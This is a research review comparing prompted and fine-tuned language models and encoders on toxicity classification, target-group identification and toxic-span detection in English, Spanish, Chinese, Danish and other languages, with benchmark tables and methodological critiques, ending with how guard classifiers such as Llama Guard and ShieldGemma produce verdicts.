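Mármol-Romero, Sepúlveda-Torres and colleagues (2026), in *Nuanced Toxicity Detection in Spanish*, found a much wider gap. Their dataset, SocialTox, contains 4,011 comments from 16 Spanish news outlets, which annotators sorted into non-toxic, slightly toxic and toxic. The middle category covers sarcasm, mockery and anger without offensive language, as in "Anda que no se les ve el plumero" ("It's obvious where they stand"). It is also the largest category, with 45% of the 968 test comments. In the two-way version of the task, slightly toxic comments count as toxic. The macro-F1 scores for that version were:

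| | Prompted with five examples | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base-bne, 125 million weights | – | 0.768 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.475 | 0.763 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.579 | 0.785 |

The fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B scored higher than the encoder, which is about a sixtieth of its size, but on a test set this small the difference could be chance. Both models beat the prompted models by too much for chance to explain. Even logistic regression on word frequencies, a far simpler method, beat both prompted models, with a score of 0.627.

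The prompted Llama-3.1-8B was too lenient. Its published scores imply that it flagged only about 37% of the toxic comments and 7% of the non-toxic ones. After fine-tuning, the same model flagged about 91% of the toxic comments and 36% of the non-toxic ones. Much of the gain came from applying a stricter standard, even though the prompt already described the categories in terms from the annotation guidelines. The scores don't show how much of the gap a lower threshold for flagging would have closed without fine-tuning.

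All models did worse when they had to tell the three levels apart. Macro-F1 fell to 0.613 for the encoder, 0.633 for the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and 0.503 for the prompted version. In separate two-way tests, the encoder distinguished non-toxic from toxic comments fairly well (0.791) but was poor at distinguishing slightly toxic from toxic ones (0.621).

People had trouble with such boundaries too. The first version of the scheme had a fourth level, "very toxic". In a pilot, the three annotators' kappa was below 0.30, mainly because they confused toxic with very toxic. Very toxic comments were also scarce, since news sites often delete them. Mármol-Romero and colleagues merged the two levels and held four rounds in which the annotators compared and adjusted their judgements, after which kappa rose to 0.74. Part of the increase comes from the merger itself, which removed any disagreement between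 toxic and very toxic, and the published figures do not separate this from the effect of the four rounds. A prompted model could benefit from what the annotators settled in those rounds only if the guidelines included it.

*ToxiTrace* (Li, Shou and colleagues, 2026) compared models on COLD, a Chinese dataset of offensive language with 5,323 test texts. Four prompted models reached almost the same accuracy: 74.5% for GPT-4o, 74.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2, 74.0% for Qwen3-8B and 73.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. A fine-tuned Chinese RoBERTa reached 82.7%. With this many texts, the margin of error is about one point, so the eight-point gap is well beyond chance. The prompted models again missed too many offensive texts. GPT-4o caught 68% of them and DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 59%, while RoBERTa caught 86%.

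### Fine-tuned LLMs against fine-tuned encoders

The Spanish and Chinese experiments, unlike the TRuST one, included fine-tuned LLMs, so their effects of training and model type can be separated. Training mattered much more than model type in both experiments. Fine-tuning raised Llama-3.1-8B's macro-F1 by 21 points in Spanish and its accuracy by 9 points in Chinese. The fine-tuned model beat an encoder trained on the same texts by two points in Spanish and a third of a point in Chinese.

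The fine-tuned LLM had a larger lead in other experiments. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with QLoRA for Offensive Language Detection* (2025), a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B had an F1 of 91.5% on comments that mix English with Urdu written in Latin letters, compared with 85.4% for RoBERTa and 83.6% for ModernBERT, a newer encoder. One possible reason is that the LLM had seen more of this kind of writing during pre-training.

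A small fine-tuned LLM can match fine-tuned encoders. In a student project, *From BERT to Qwen*, Mon Gomis, Fenollosa Arguedas and Lecumberri Arteta (2025) fine-tuned a Qwen1.5 model with only half a billion weights on English hate speech. It slightly outperformed two fine-tuned encoders, DistilBERT and a RoBERTa trained on tweets, both of which had F1 scores above 0.80. The absolute scores are probably too high. The students balanced the data partly by oversampling non-hateful sentences, which normally means duplicating them, and they seem to have done this before setting 30% aside for testing. If so, the training set contained copies of some test sentences. This would have helped all three models, so it matters less for the comparison between them.

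### Claude 5.5 models on English news comments

Most of the prompted models above date from 2024 or 2025. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (Yue, 2026) tested two current ones, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, on Civil Comments, an archive of news-site comments rated by crowd workers. A comment counts as toxic if at least half of its raters called it toxic or very toxic, and 7.6% of the comments meet this threshold. Both models received the same four-level question and definitions as the raters.

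Claude Sonnet 5.5 labelled a sample of 60,668 comments and flagged more than three times as many as the crowd did. To remove this difference, Yue also asked it to rate each comment from 0 to 100, then flagged the same number of comments as the crowd had, choosing those with the highest ratings. The encoders labelled 1.25 million comments.

| | Comments flagged | Toxic comments caught | Kappa with the crowd |
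|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, its own answer | 27.1% | 75% | 0.23 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, at the crowd's flag rate | 7.5% | 38% | 0.33 |
| One human rater | 10.0% | 60% | 0.43 |
| DistilBERT, at the crowd's flag rate | 7.6% | 63% | 0.60 |
| RoBERTa, at the crowd's flag rate | 7.6% | 73% | 0.71 |

Only about a fifth of the comments that Claude Sonnet 5.5 labeled toxic were toxic by the crowd's standard. Adjusting the flag rate helped but closed only a small part of the gap. The LLM therefore differs from the crowd both in how many comments it flags and in which ones it rates most toxic. Claude Haiku 5.5 was similar, with a kappa of 0.25 from its own answers and 0.31 from its ratings.

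However, the comments come from the training file of a public competition, and developers had trained both encoders at least partly on that file, so RoBERTa's 0.71 is probably too high. DistilBERT's developer had used only a tenth of the file, so most of the comments were new to the model, and its 0.60 is the fairer score to compare with 0.33.

### Cases in which prompting matched or beat training

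The clearest win for prompting comes from Danish. Adl Zarabi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs*, used DKHate, a set of 3,289 Facebook and Reddit comments of which 13% are offensive. They tried eleven prompts on each of four LLMs from 2024 (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2 7B) and fine-tuned three encoders. They split the data in two ways, and they tested both on a balanced selection and on the natural mix. These are the best F1 scores for offensive comments, leaving out encoders that flagged every text:

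| Test set | Prompted LLM | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced, 85 texts | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Balanced, 255 texts | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Natural mix, 329 texts | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Natural mix, 987 texts | 0.42 | 0.35 |

The comparison favours the LLMs because each of their figures comes from the best of many combinations of model and prompt, chosen by test-set score. On the balanced set of 85 texts, only 3 of the 44 zero-shot combinations beat the 0.66 that a program would score by flagging every text. The encoders were weak as well. Some training runs produced models that gave nearly every text the same label, and the team repeated those runs up to five times and kept the best test score. Adl Zarabi and colleagues regard how the two approaches would compare with equal tuning effort as an open question.

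Still, the prompted models led on all four test sets. The balanced training sets had at most 680 comments, and the natural ones had only a few hundred offensive examples. A team with so little labelled text may well do better with a prompt than with a fine-tuned encoder, if it can find a good prompt without using the test labels. Fine-tuning an LLM looks better still, if the team can do it. The best fine-tuned LLM reached 0.84 on the 85 balanced texts and 0.62 on the 329 texts with the natural mix.

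Prompted models sometimes match fine-tuned ones in English too, as o4-mini did on TRuST. Adl Zarabi and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which FLAN-T5, an older instruction-following model from Google, matched a fine-tuned RoBERTa on three of eight English datasets without any training on them. It did not match RoBERTa on the Spanish and Italian datasets.

Some prompted models have also agreed closely with human labels in tests that did not include a fine-tuned model. *Moderating Harm* (Muminovic, 2025) tested three LLMs on 5,080 YouTube comments, using a short prompt that did not define harm. GPT-4.1 did best, with an F1 of 0.863. It matched the final labels for 93% of the comments, while the two annotators had initially agreed on 91%. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of hostility towards AI, GPT-5.4-mini reached a kappa of 0.72 with human labels on 766 posts. A fine-tuned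 model might have scored higher or lower on either dataset, but prompting did well enough on both that training would have had little room to improve on it.

### Worked examples and reasoning

Adding labelled examples to a prompt is an easy way to show an LLM how the annotators decide. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a survey, describes few-shot prompting as effectively bridging the gap with fine-tuned models. The gains can be large. In *Beyond Fine-Tuning* (2026), a handful of examples raised the F1 of GPT-3.5 on Roman Urdu hate speech from 0.67 to 0.86. Mon Gomis and colleagues gave eight examples to Gemma 3 1B, a very small LLM, and its F1 rose by 0.15 to 0.20.

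Both of these models were already weak, and stronger ones have gained less from examples. On TRuST, examples improved toxicity detection only for GPT-4o, and only when it was given at least three. No LLM outperformed RoBERTa. In Spanish, five examples worked better than three or none, but the best prompted model still scored 19 points below the encoder. In Danish, eight examples improved 65% of the combinations of model and prompt. The survey's claim therefore holds for some models and datasets but is too strong as a general rule.

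There is less evidence that reasoning helps. Atil and colleagues tested models trained to reason and chain-of-thought prompts, which ask a model to reason in writing before it answers. Neither reliably improved toxicity detection. o4-mini scored well, but it differs from GPT-4o in more than its reasoning, so its score doesn't show that reasoning helps. The Danish experiment also included a prompt called chain-of-thought, but it asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the reasoning could not influence the answer. The other reasoning models in the TRuST experiment were two Llama models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1. Systems released in 2026 reason much better than these, so Atil and colleagues' result may not apply to them.

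### Why the gap varies

The table below gives the best result of each kind. The measures differ between rows, so the gaps are only roughly comparable.

| Experiment | Measure | Prompted LLM | Fine-tuned encoder | Fine-tuned LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atil and colleagues, English | Accuracy | 0.78 | 0.79 | – |
| Mármol-Romero and colleagues, Spanish | Macro-F1 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Li and colleagues, Chinese | Accuracy | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
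| Yue, English | Kappa | 0.33 | 0.60 to 0.71 | – |
| Adl Zarabi and colleagues, Danish, 329 texts | F1 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.62 |

Model size explains part of the contrast between TRuST and SocialTox. The Spanish team prompted only small models, and the one with eight billion parameters did considerably better than the one with three billion. The gap would probably have been narrower if they had prompted GPT-4o. But size seems to matter less beyond about eight billion parameters. On COLD, Qwen3-8B did as well as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.2. On ToxiCN, a second Chinese dataset that Li and colleagues used, it was more accurate than the far larger DeepSeek-V3.2 (71% to 61%). DeepSeek-V3.2 was much more lenient there and caught only 36% of the toxic texts, while Qwen3-8B caught 83%.

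Language is a weaker explanation. LLMs are trained on more English text than Spanish or Danish, and FLAN-T5 did worse outside English. But one of the largest gaps in the table is for an English dataset and a current model, and the prompted models outperformed the trained ones in Danish.

Whether a fine-tuned or a prompted model does better probably depends largely on how the dataset was labelled. Muminovic's annotators marked bullying, sustained harassment, severe insults and death-related threats, which most people would recognise as harmful without special instructions. SocialTox's labels also cover sarcasm and mockery, and the prompted Llama was more lenient, missing most of the toxic comments. On Civil Comments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was stricter than the crowd annotators and called many comments toxic that they had tolerated. Fine-tuning should therefore help most where the annotators' standard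 is hard to guess.

The amount of training data also differs greatly between experiments. The Danish encoders were trained on about 500 to 2,600 comments, the Spanish ones on 3,043, those for TRuST on about 10,000, and the DistilBERT in Yue's comparison on roughly 180,000. The encoder did worse than the prompted LLM in the experiment with the least data and much better in the one with the most. TRuST does not fit this pattern, since RoBERTa had almost no advantage over the best LLM after training on 10,000 texts. The experiments differ in so many ways that no single factor can account for all the results.

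### Mistakes that the overall score hides

A fine-tuned model can score well on a same-dataset test by learning patterns that hold only in that dataset. Mármol-Romero and colleagues replaced the names of people and organisations in SocialTox with placeholders. The fine-tuned encoder's macro-F1 fell only from 0.768 to 0.758 on the two-way task, but its F1 for toxic comments on the three-level task fell from 0.450 to 0.378. It had partly learned which names tend to appear in toxic comments. Relying on these names works as long as the test comments come from the same news sites and concern the same politicians, but it could fail after an election.

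Prompted models also make systematic mistakes that an overall score does not show. Yue found that Claude Haiku 5.5 often mistakes direct address for hostility. It flagged 12% of the non-toxic comments without "you" or a related word, and 51% of those with four or more such words. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. A forum where users mostly reply to one another would therefore get many more false alarms than one where they comment on an article, even if the two were equally civil.

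Sarcasm affects the two kinds of model in opposite ways. *SarcasTraps* (2026) tests hate speech detectors on sarcastic and non-sarcastic Turkish texts. On the sarcastic texts, the fine-tuned encoders mainly erred by missing hate speech, and all four encoder set-ups missed the same 23 hateful texts in every training run. The zero-shot LLMs often flagged sarcastic political criticism as hate speech. An encoder and an LLM with the same F1 could therefore fail different users, because the encoder could leave sarcastic abuse online while the LLM could remove satire.

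## Target groups and toxic spans: trained and prompted models on the same dataset

A moderator often needs to know whom a comment attacks and which words make it toxic. In the 2025 TRuST experiment, the best prompted LLMs named the target group almost as well as fine-tuned encoders, and adding worked examples to the prompt seems to have put some of the LLMs ahead. Fine-tuned models had a clearer lead at marking toxic words, but the size of that lead depends on how strictly researchers score where a span starts and ends.

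### Naming the target group

Atil and colleagues tested target-group identification on the same 982 texts as toxicity. They used two sets of labels, the 24 fine ones (such as "Mexican", "Muslim" and "no target") and a handful of broad ones (such as "ethnicity", "religion" and "no target"). The LLMs in this table received no examples:

| | Fine labels, accuracy | Fine labels, F1 | Broad labels, accuracy |
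|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4o | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| o4-mini | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.15 | 0.49 |

With the fine labels, BERT got about 10 more texts right than GPT-4o, which could easily be due to chance. RoBERTa did slightly worse than both GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The differences between LLMs were much larger. Llama 3.1 8B got 48% of the texts right, 12 percentage points more than a program that always answers "no target". Its accuracy also differed by 42 points between texts about Black people and texts about white people.

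Atil and colleagues attribute that model's F1 of 0.15 to an inability to understand the social targets of toxic language, but the format of its answers may be part of the reason. A Llama 70B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output had an F1 of only 0.25 despite an accuracy of 0.69. Common scoring software counts every label a model writes as a class, even one that isn't on the list, and gives an invented label such as "Turkish people" an F1 of zero. A model that averaged an F1 of 0.65 on the 24 real labels and also wrote 38 invented ones would have a macro-F1 of 0.25.

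As expected, the encoders were more accurate on the broad labels than on the fine ones, but GPT-4o's accuracy was nine points lower. This probably has more to do with the prompt than with GPT-4o's knowledge of social groups. Atil and colleagues combined the annotators' fine labels to get the broad ones, so each fine label belongs to exactly one broad label. If the correct fine label is "Mexican", both that answer and the wrong answer "Latino" translate to the correct broad label, "ethnicity". Translating GPT-4o's fine answers into broad labels would therefore have given an accuracy of at least 0.75, reducing BERT's lead from 14 points to five at most.

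The prompt for the broad labels has at least two faults that could explain the drop. It lists politics both as its own category and as part of "other", and about 11% of the human-labelled training texts are about politics. It also omits the rule that refugees and the Middle East belong under "other". GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both often confused "ethnicity" with "other", as would be expected if they had to guess where those groups belong. BERT could learn the scheme from the training labels instead.

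Examples helped every LLM with the fine labels. Adding one similar training text and its label to the prompt raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy from 0.48 to 0.64. Atil and colleagues write that LLMs given examples did not surpass the fine-tuned models "apart from prediction of target group", which implies that some did surpass them on this task. They still state in the abstract of the July 2026 version that fine-tuned models outperform LLMs on all three tasks. For target groups, the 2025 results support this only for LLMs without examples, and even then BERT's lead over GPT-4o is too small to count as evidence.

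Retrieving examples in this way requires the same 10,000 or so labelled texts as training BERT, so it doesn't save any annotation. It may also have been unusually effective on TRuST. If the GPT-3 texts include many near-duplicates, the training text most similar to a test text will often have the same target. A program that copied that text's label might then do well without an LLM. Testing such a program would show how much the LLM adds.

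Atil and colleagues also tested whether giving a model the target group improves toxicity detection. It didn't help RoBERTa, and it made two of the LLMs worse. When the prompt named the group, GPT-4o's F1 for toxicity fell from 0.77 to 0.71 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's fell from 0.77 to 0.70, because both models missed more toxic texts.

### How models mark words

To find toxic spans, a fine-tuned encoder classifies every token. A common scheme has three labels: B for the beginning of a span, I for a token inside it and O for a token outside. In "You stupid idiot", the correct labels are O, B and I. The separate B label lets the model mark two adjacent spans as distinct. The software records where each token starts and ends in the original text, so it can convert the labels directly into character positions.

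A prompted LLM writes text, which software then has to match to positions in the comment. TRuST prompts the model to copy the comment and put brackets around the toxic words. If the model corrects a spelling mistake or drops an emoji while copying, the positions no longer line up. With other prompts, the model lists only the toxic words, which is ambiguous when a word occurs twice. In "Don't call him an idiot, idiot", only the second "idiot" is an insult, but the answer "idiot" could refer to either.

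LLMs may also paraphrase. *System Report for CCL25-Eval Task 10* (2025), an entry in a competition on Chinese hate speech, uses a prompt requiring that the offensive part "must be a continuous fragment from the original text" and that the predicate be complete, not cut off arbitrarily. Such rules help only if the annotators followed them too.

### Scoring a span

Suppose annotators marked "stupid idiot" and a model marks only "idiot". The annotators' span has 12 characters, including the space, and the model found five of them. Everything it marked is correct, so its precision is 1, its recall is 5/12 and its F1 is

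2 × 1 × 0.417 / (1 + 0.417) = 0.59

Counting words instead of characters gives a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.67. Stricter rules give no credit at all. For one of their scores, Li and colleagues count a predicted span as correct only if it covers more than half of the annotators' span, and "idiot" covers 42%. The table compares this answer with one that marks a word too many:

| Scoring rule | "idiot" | "You stupid idiot" |
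|---|---|---|
| F1 by character | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| F1 by word | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| More than half of the span covered | wrong | correct |
| Exact match | wrong | wrong |

The rule about covering half the span is lenient towards models that mark too much. As Li and colleagues describe it, marking the whole comment would count as correct, so the rule needs a second score alongside it, such as the character F1 they also report. Exact match is too strict, because a span with one extra word scores the same as a span in the wrong part of the comment.

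### Toxic spans on TRuST

A fine-tuned SpanBERT had the highest F1 for toxic spans on TRuST. Only GPT-4o came close:

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpanBERT, fine-tuned | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o | 0.55 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Llama 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's output | 0.45 | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
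| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.66 | 0.22 | 0.33 |

GPT-4o marked too many words as toxic, and Llama 3.1 70B marked too few. GPT-4o found more of the toxic words than SpanBERT did, but almost half of what it marked was not toxic according to the annotators. Llama 3.1 70B missed more than three-quarters of the toxic words. SpanBERT gives every token a score that a developer could adjust to correct such mistakes, but an LLM has no score per word.

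SpanBERT's lead over GPT-4o may be larger than five points. GPT-4o's F1 is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, but SpanBERT's F1 is lower than both its precision and its recall, which a harmonic mean can't be. Atil and colleagues probably calculated SpanBERT's F1 separately for each text and then averaged the results, which usually gives a lower figure than the harmonic mean of average precision and recall, and never a higher one. The harmonic mean of SpanBERT's precision and recall is about 0.715.

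In about a third of the texts, the annotators had marked the whole sentence as toxic. Most models, including SpanBERT, scored much higher on these texts than on those with specific toxic words. This is partly a result of the scoring, because a model can't mark a wrong word when every word counts as toxic.

Whole-sentence spans also give a high score to a baseline that marks every word as toxic. Suppose the annotators marked the whole sentence in 35% of the toxic texts and a fifth of the words in each of the others. The baseline would then have an average precision of 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.2 = 0.48 and a recall of 1. Their harmonic mean is 0.65, the same as GPT-4o's F1. The actual share of toxic words may be different, but because the baseline can score this high, researchers should report it and give separate scores for whole sentences and specific words. The Llama 70B model with a recall of 0.87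 behaved rather like this baseline, and Atil and colleagues found that it was far worse at marking specific words than whole sentences.

Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised Llama 3.1 70B's F1 from 0.33 to 0.54 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 0.53 to 0.56, but it lowered GPT-4o's from 0.65 to 0.59 and Llama 3.1 8B's from 0.48 to 0.26. Worked examples helped the Llama models, and they helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet when there were at least two, but no LLM matched SpanBERT.

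### Learning spans without span labels

Span labels are expensive, while many datasets already have a toxic or non-toxic label for each text. In *From the Detection of Toxic Spans in Online Discussions to the Analysis*, Pavlopoulos, Laugier and colleagues (2022) tested whether an ordinary toxicity classifier could also find the toxic words. They built ToxicSpans, one of TRuST's source datasets, from about 11,000 toxic comments in Civil Comments. Three crowdworkers marked the toxic spans in each comment, and a character counted as toxic if at least two of them had marked it.

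Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained some models on these marked words, including SpanBERT and a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that processes a text word by word in both directions. They trained other models only on whether a whole comment was toxic. To get spans from these, they used the model's attention weights, which determine how much each word contributes to the model's summary of the text. They marked the words whose weight exceeded a threshold, a method called rationale extraction.

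| | F1 by character |
|---|---|
| SpanBERT, trained on spans | 0.63 |
| BERT, trained on spans | 0.60 |
| BiLSTM, trained on spans | 0.59 |
| BiLSTM, rationale extraction | 0.58 |
| BERT, rationale extraction | 0.49 |
| List of words marked in the training data | 0.41 |

The BiLSTM did almost as well without span labels as with them. Training it on 80,000 more comments, also without span labels, raised its score from 0.577 to 0.588, compared with 0.589 for the version trained on spans. BERT was better than the BiLSTM at separating toxic from non-toxic comments, with an AUC of 0.96 compared with 0.91, but its attention weights were much worse at identifying the toxic words.

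All these scores are inflated because about 5,000 of the 11,000 comments have no toxic span. In some, the toxicity isn't in particular words, and in others the crowdworkers disagreed about which words were toxic. Pavlopoulos and colleagues gave a model an F1 of 1 on these comments if it marked nothing and 0 if it marked anything. A program that never marks a word would therefore score about 0.45, which is higher than the word list and only slightly lower than BERT with rationale extraction. SpanBERT scored about 18 points above that baseline, and the BiLSTM with rationale extraction about 12.

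Li and colleagues combined rationale extraction with an LLM in 2026. Chinese encoders usually process one character at a time, but a Chinese insult often consists of several. Picking out the most influential characters therefore tends to give fragments. Their method, ToxiTrace, first trains an encoder to classify whole texts. It then calculates how sensitive the encoder's decision is to each character and looks for sharp rises and falls in these values, which suggest where a span starts and ends. Google's LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro corrects the spans. A further round of training penalizes the encoder whenever a character outside the corrected spans affects its decision nearly as much as, or more than, a character inside them.

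They tested the result on 2,533 toxic texts with human span labels:

| | F1 by character | Time for the test |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, most influential 15% of characters | 0.43 | 2 minutes |
| RoBERTa, continuous spans | 0.55 | 2 minutes |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.71 | 13 minutes |
| Qwen3-8B, prompted | 0.75 | 15 minutes |
| RoBERTa with ToxiTrace | 0.78 | 2 minutes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 0.80 | about 1.5 hours |

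Gemini 2.5 Pro's first place is consistent with the TRuST result, because none of the encoders here were trained on human span labels. RoBERTa was trained on spans labeled by Gemini and came within two points of Gemini's score while running far faster. A platform could use an LLM once to label training data, instead of running it on every comment.

Every text in this test was toxic, so the models only had to find the toxic part. In practice, a system must first decide whether a text is toxic. Prompted LLMs were much worse at that in the same paper, where GPT-4o missed about a third of the offensive texts in COLD. For Chinese at least, it may be best to have a fine-tuned encoder pick out the toxic comments and an LLM mark the toxic words in them.

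A classifier's decision can depend on words other than those people would mark. Li and colleagues tested whether the extracted words affected the decision by hiding them and classifying the text again. This lowered the encoder's confidence that the text was toxic more after ToxiTrace training than before it. Hiding the same number of random characters did not lower it. When an LLM marks words in a comment that a separate classifier has flagged, the words may look convincing but have had no effect on the classifier's decision.

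### Matching insults with their targets

A comment can attack several people at once, and a list of toxic words doesn't show which word applies to whom. *Target-Based Offensive Language Identification* (Zampieri, Morgan and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with TBO, a dataset of about 4,700 tweets. Annotators recorded triples of a target, an argument (the offensive words) and whether the argument harms the target. "Peter is an idiot and an asshole, and so is John" gives four triples, since each man gets both insults. "Oh shit stay safe!!" has an offensive word but no target, and is harmless.

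Zampieri and colleagues' best model was based on BERT and predicted all three parts together. Its F1 was 0.44 for target words, 0.26 for arguments, and 0.23 for complete triples with exact boundaries. The annotators agreed well on targets (kappa 0.78) and harmfulness (0.81). The researchers report no kappa for arguments, so some of the low scores may come from annotators drawing the boundaries differently.

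Bai, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *STATE ToxiCN*, created a similar benchmark for Chinese, with a fourth field for the social group under attack. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in another *System Report for CCL25-Eval Task 10*, cite scores of 0.16 for GPT-4o and 0.35 for a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an LLM with seven billion weights. Each is the average of an exact-match score and a more lenient one that accepts spans more than 50% similar. Fine-tuned versions of two guard classifiers also scored about 0.35, so their earlier training for safety work gave no advantage on this task.

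Wang and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-7B's score to 0.38. They added a similar labelled text to each prompt, in training and in use, and had the model answer repeatedly until one answer had come up about 200 times. The repetition alone added about one point and required a very large amount of computation.

GPT-4o is an old model by now. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SPAR-Hate*, tested GPT-5.4 on the same benchmark, but with only three fields, leaving out the social group. They did not run a full comparison with fine-tuned models, but it is possible to set their results beside those that Wang and colleagues report:

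| | Fields | Exact match | Partial match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 4 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
| mT5-base, fine-tuned | 4 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted with examples | 3 | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4, prompted with SPAR-Hate | 3 | 0.13 | 0.34 |

The two teams used slightly different versions of the data and may have calculated F1 slightly differently, so small differences in scores mean little. But GPT-5.4 scored only about half as high as Qwen2.5-7B on exact matches, even though its task was easier. It also scored lower than mT5-base, a far smaller model from 2020. The gap between trained and prompted models is therefore not just a result of testing old LLMs, although models newer than GPT-5.4 could do better.

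GPT-5.4 mostly found the right part of the text but chose different boundaries. For arguments alone, its score with examples was 0.62 when overlapping spans counted and 0.19 when they had to match exactly. For targets, which are often a single name or pronoun, the scores were closer, at 0.66 and 0.54. A moderator who only wants the offensive part highlighted may not notice the different boundaries, but they would have a much larger effect on a program that deletes or replaces the marked words.

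Exact matching also produced a strange ranking in English. On 800 tweets from TBO, GPT-5.4 with examples got an F1 of 0.03 for complete triples, while Qwen3-14B, a much smaller model, got 0.11 without examples. Qwen3-14B probably scored higher because its spans happened to be closer in length to the annotators', rather than because it understands English insults better.

Prompt structure can change such scores considerably. In SPAR-Hate, the LLM first splits a comment into parts with one target each. It then analyses each part three times, as a victim, as a moderator and as a bystander who knows the local culture. A final step discards answers whose words do not occur in the comment and selects from the rest, favouring those that several roles support. This method raised GPT-5.4's F1 for complete English triples from 0.03 to 0.16.

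The roles themselves seem to matter in English. When Lyu and colleagues kept the rest of the system but used the same neutral prompt three times, GPT-5.4 scored 0.07. In Chinese, the roles made almost no difference to its exact score for complete triples. The most common remaining error was an argument with too many words. The procedure is also slow. With Qwen3-14B, the English run took more than eight hours on two graphics cards.

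SPAR-Hate's best English result is below the 0.23 of the BERT-based model from 2023, though the two were tested on different tweets. Lyu and colleagues also trained a four-billion-parameter model on the output of their Qwen3-14B system. Its average score was within 0.2 points of that system's in English and slightly higher in Chinese. As with ToxiTrace, a small model could learn most of what a larger one does by training on the larger model's answers.

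### Targets that no word names

Many attacks don't name their target. Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2022), in *Annotating Targets of Toxic Language at the Span Level*, had crowdworkers mark every word that refers to the target, including pronouns, in 3,480 posts from HateXplain. In one post, the writer complains that "they" do nothing except go to the mosque. The correct target span is "They", but the word "mosque" is the clue that the post is about Muslims. A fine-tuned RoBERTa reached an F1 of 0.79 on this dataset, but a model can mark "They" correctly without knowing which group it refers to. Target labels such as TRuST's avoid this problem because they don't have to correspond to any word in the text.

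The boundaries of a target also depend partly on convention. Barbarestani and colleagues told crowdworkers to mark complete noun phrases, including adjectives, so in "He is a stupid Muslim" the target includes "stupid". In TBO, "stupid" would be the argument. A prompt that only asks for the target doesn't tell the LLM which rule to follow.

Other attacks refer to a group through a stereotype. Jafari and Allan, in *Target Span Detection for Implicit Harmful Content*, illustrate this with a harmless stand-in, a post that demands the removal of songwriters and then calls them "piano brains". A model should mark both "songwriters", which names the group, and "piano brains", which only hints at it. To create training data, they had three people mark 50 texts and compared the results with those of four LLMs, using two prompts each. Of the LLMs, GPT-3.5 came closest to the combined human answers,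 with a score of 0.70, while the three people scored 0.71, 0.62 and 0.52. They then used GPT-3.5 to label the whole dataset of 57,000 texts.

The comparison between GPT-3.5 and the human annotators is rough. The combined answers include everything that any of the three annotators marked, which raises each annotator's score. Choosing the best of eight combinations of model and prompt on the same 50 texts raises GPT-3.5's score. Fifty texts are also too few to establish that GPT-3.5 is as good as a human annotator.

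A RoBERTa model trained on GPT-3.5's labels reached F1 scores of 0.77 to 0.81 on new texts, but GPT-3.5 had labelled those texts too, so the scores measure how well RoBERTa imitates GPT-3.5. Jafari and Allan also used a separate dataset with human labels, on which a model trained on about 2,000 human-labelled texts scored 0.52 and the best model trained on GPT-3.5's labels scored 0.51. With only 247 test texts, the two are effectively tied. So GPT-3.5's labels were about as useful for training as a small human-labelled set, though neither model did well.

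In more than a quarter of the texts that RoBERTa got wrong, at least one span was too short, for example "European" instead of "European people". RoBERTa also missed disguised spellings and indirect references. In the songwriter example, an indirect reference would be "conservatory graduates", which shares no word with the group's name and isn't itself an insult.

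## Guard classifiers and moderation services on labelled test sets

Guard classifiers and moderation services need no labelled examples from the user, because their developers have already trained them. But each developer used its own rules about what counts as unsafe, and these differ from the rules used to label a dataset such as TRuST. A low score can therefore mean that a detector is bad at recognising toxic language, or that it correctly applies a policy the annotators didn't use.

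### How a guard reaches a verdict

A request to Llama Guard contains the policy, the conversation and an instruction to judge either the user's message or the chatbot's reply. The model's first output token is "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it adds a line with the numbers of the violated categories. To make the verdict depend on the policy in the request, Inan and colleagues altered some training examples by deleting every violated category from the policy and changing the label to "safe". A model that had only memorised what is harmful would get these examples wrong.

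Each request to ShieldGemma contains a single rule, such as a ban on hate speech, and the model answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the text breaks it. For an overall verdict, the software takes the highest score across all the rules. Most of the 10,500 training examples came from an LLM, and three people labelled each one. An example in *ShieldGemma* is a request for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are, which is unlike an insult in a comment section.

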